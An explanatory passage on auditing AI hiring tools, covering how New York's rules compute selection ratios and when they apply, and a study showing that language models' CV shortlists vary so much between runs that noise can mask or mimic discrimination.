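New York's law requires employers to publish selection ratios but sets no minimum. For a tool that produces scores, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median, regardless of the employer's cut-off. In the two-group example those shares are 48% and 32%, so the audit would report a ratio of 0.67, although the ratio for job offers is 0.6. The law applies only if the tool's output counts for more than any other criterion or can overrule people's conclusions. An employer that gives its recruiters' judgment more weight than the tool's output may therefore avoid the audit.

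Audits of language models also have to separate bias from random variation between runs. Ul Haq and colleagues scored 572 CVs repeatedly, then added names or statements that signalled gender, ethnicity or origin. When the models scored the same CVs again, 18.3% of the places on GPT-6.1 Sol's five-person shortlists changed from run to run, and 29.6% on GPT-6 Luna's. Adding the signals removed between 3.7% and 14.8% of the people on GPT-6.1 Sol's original shortlists, no more than rerunning the model on the same CVs did. JEV, a model that returns probabilities for fixed options instead of writing text, was far more stable, and the signals changed its scores by at most 0.37 points out of 100.

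Someone who ran either GPT model only once could easily mistake noise for discrimination, or miss discrimination because of the noise. Changing names tests only whether a model reacts to a person's identity. The model in the two-group example could ignore names and still produce a ratio of 0.6, so an employer also has to measure its selection rates.
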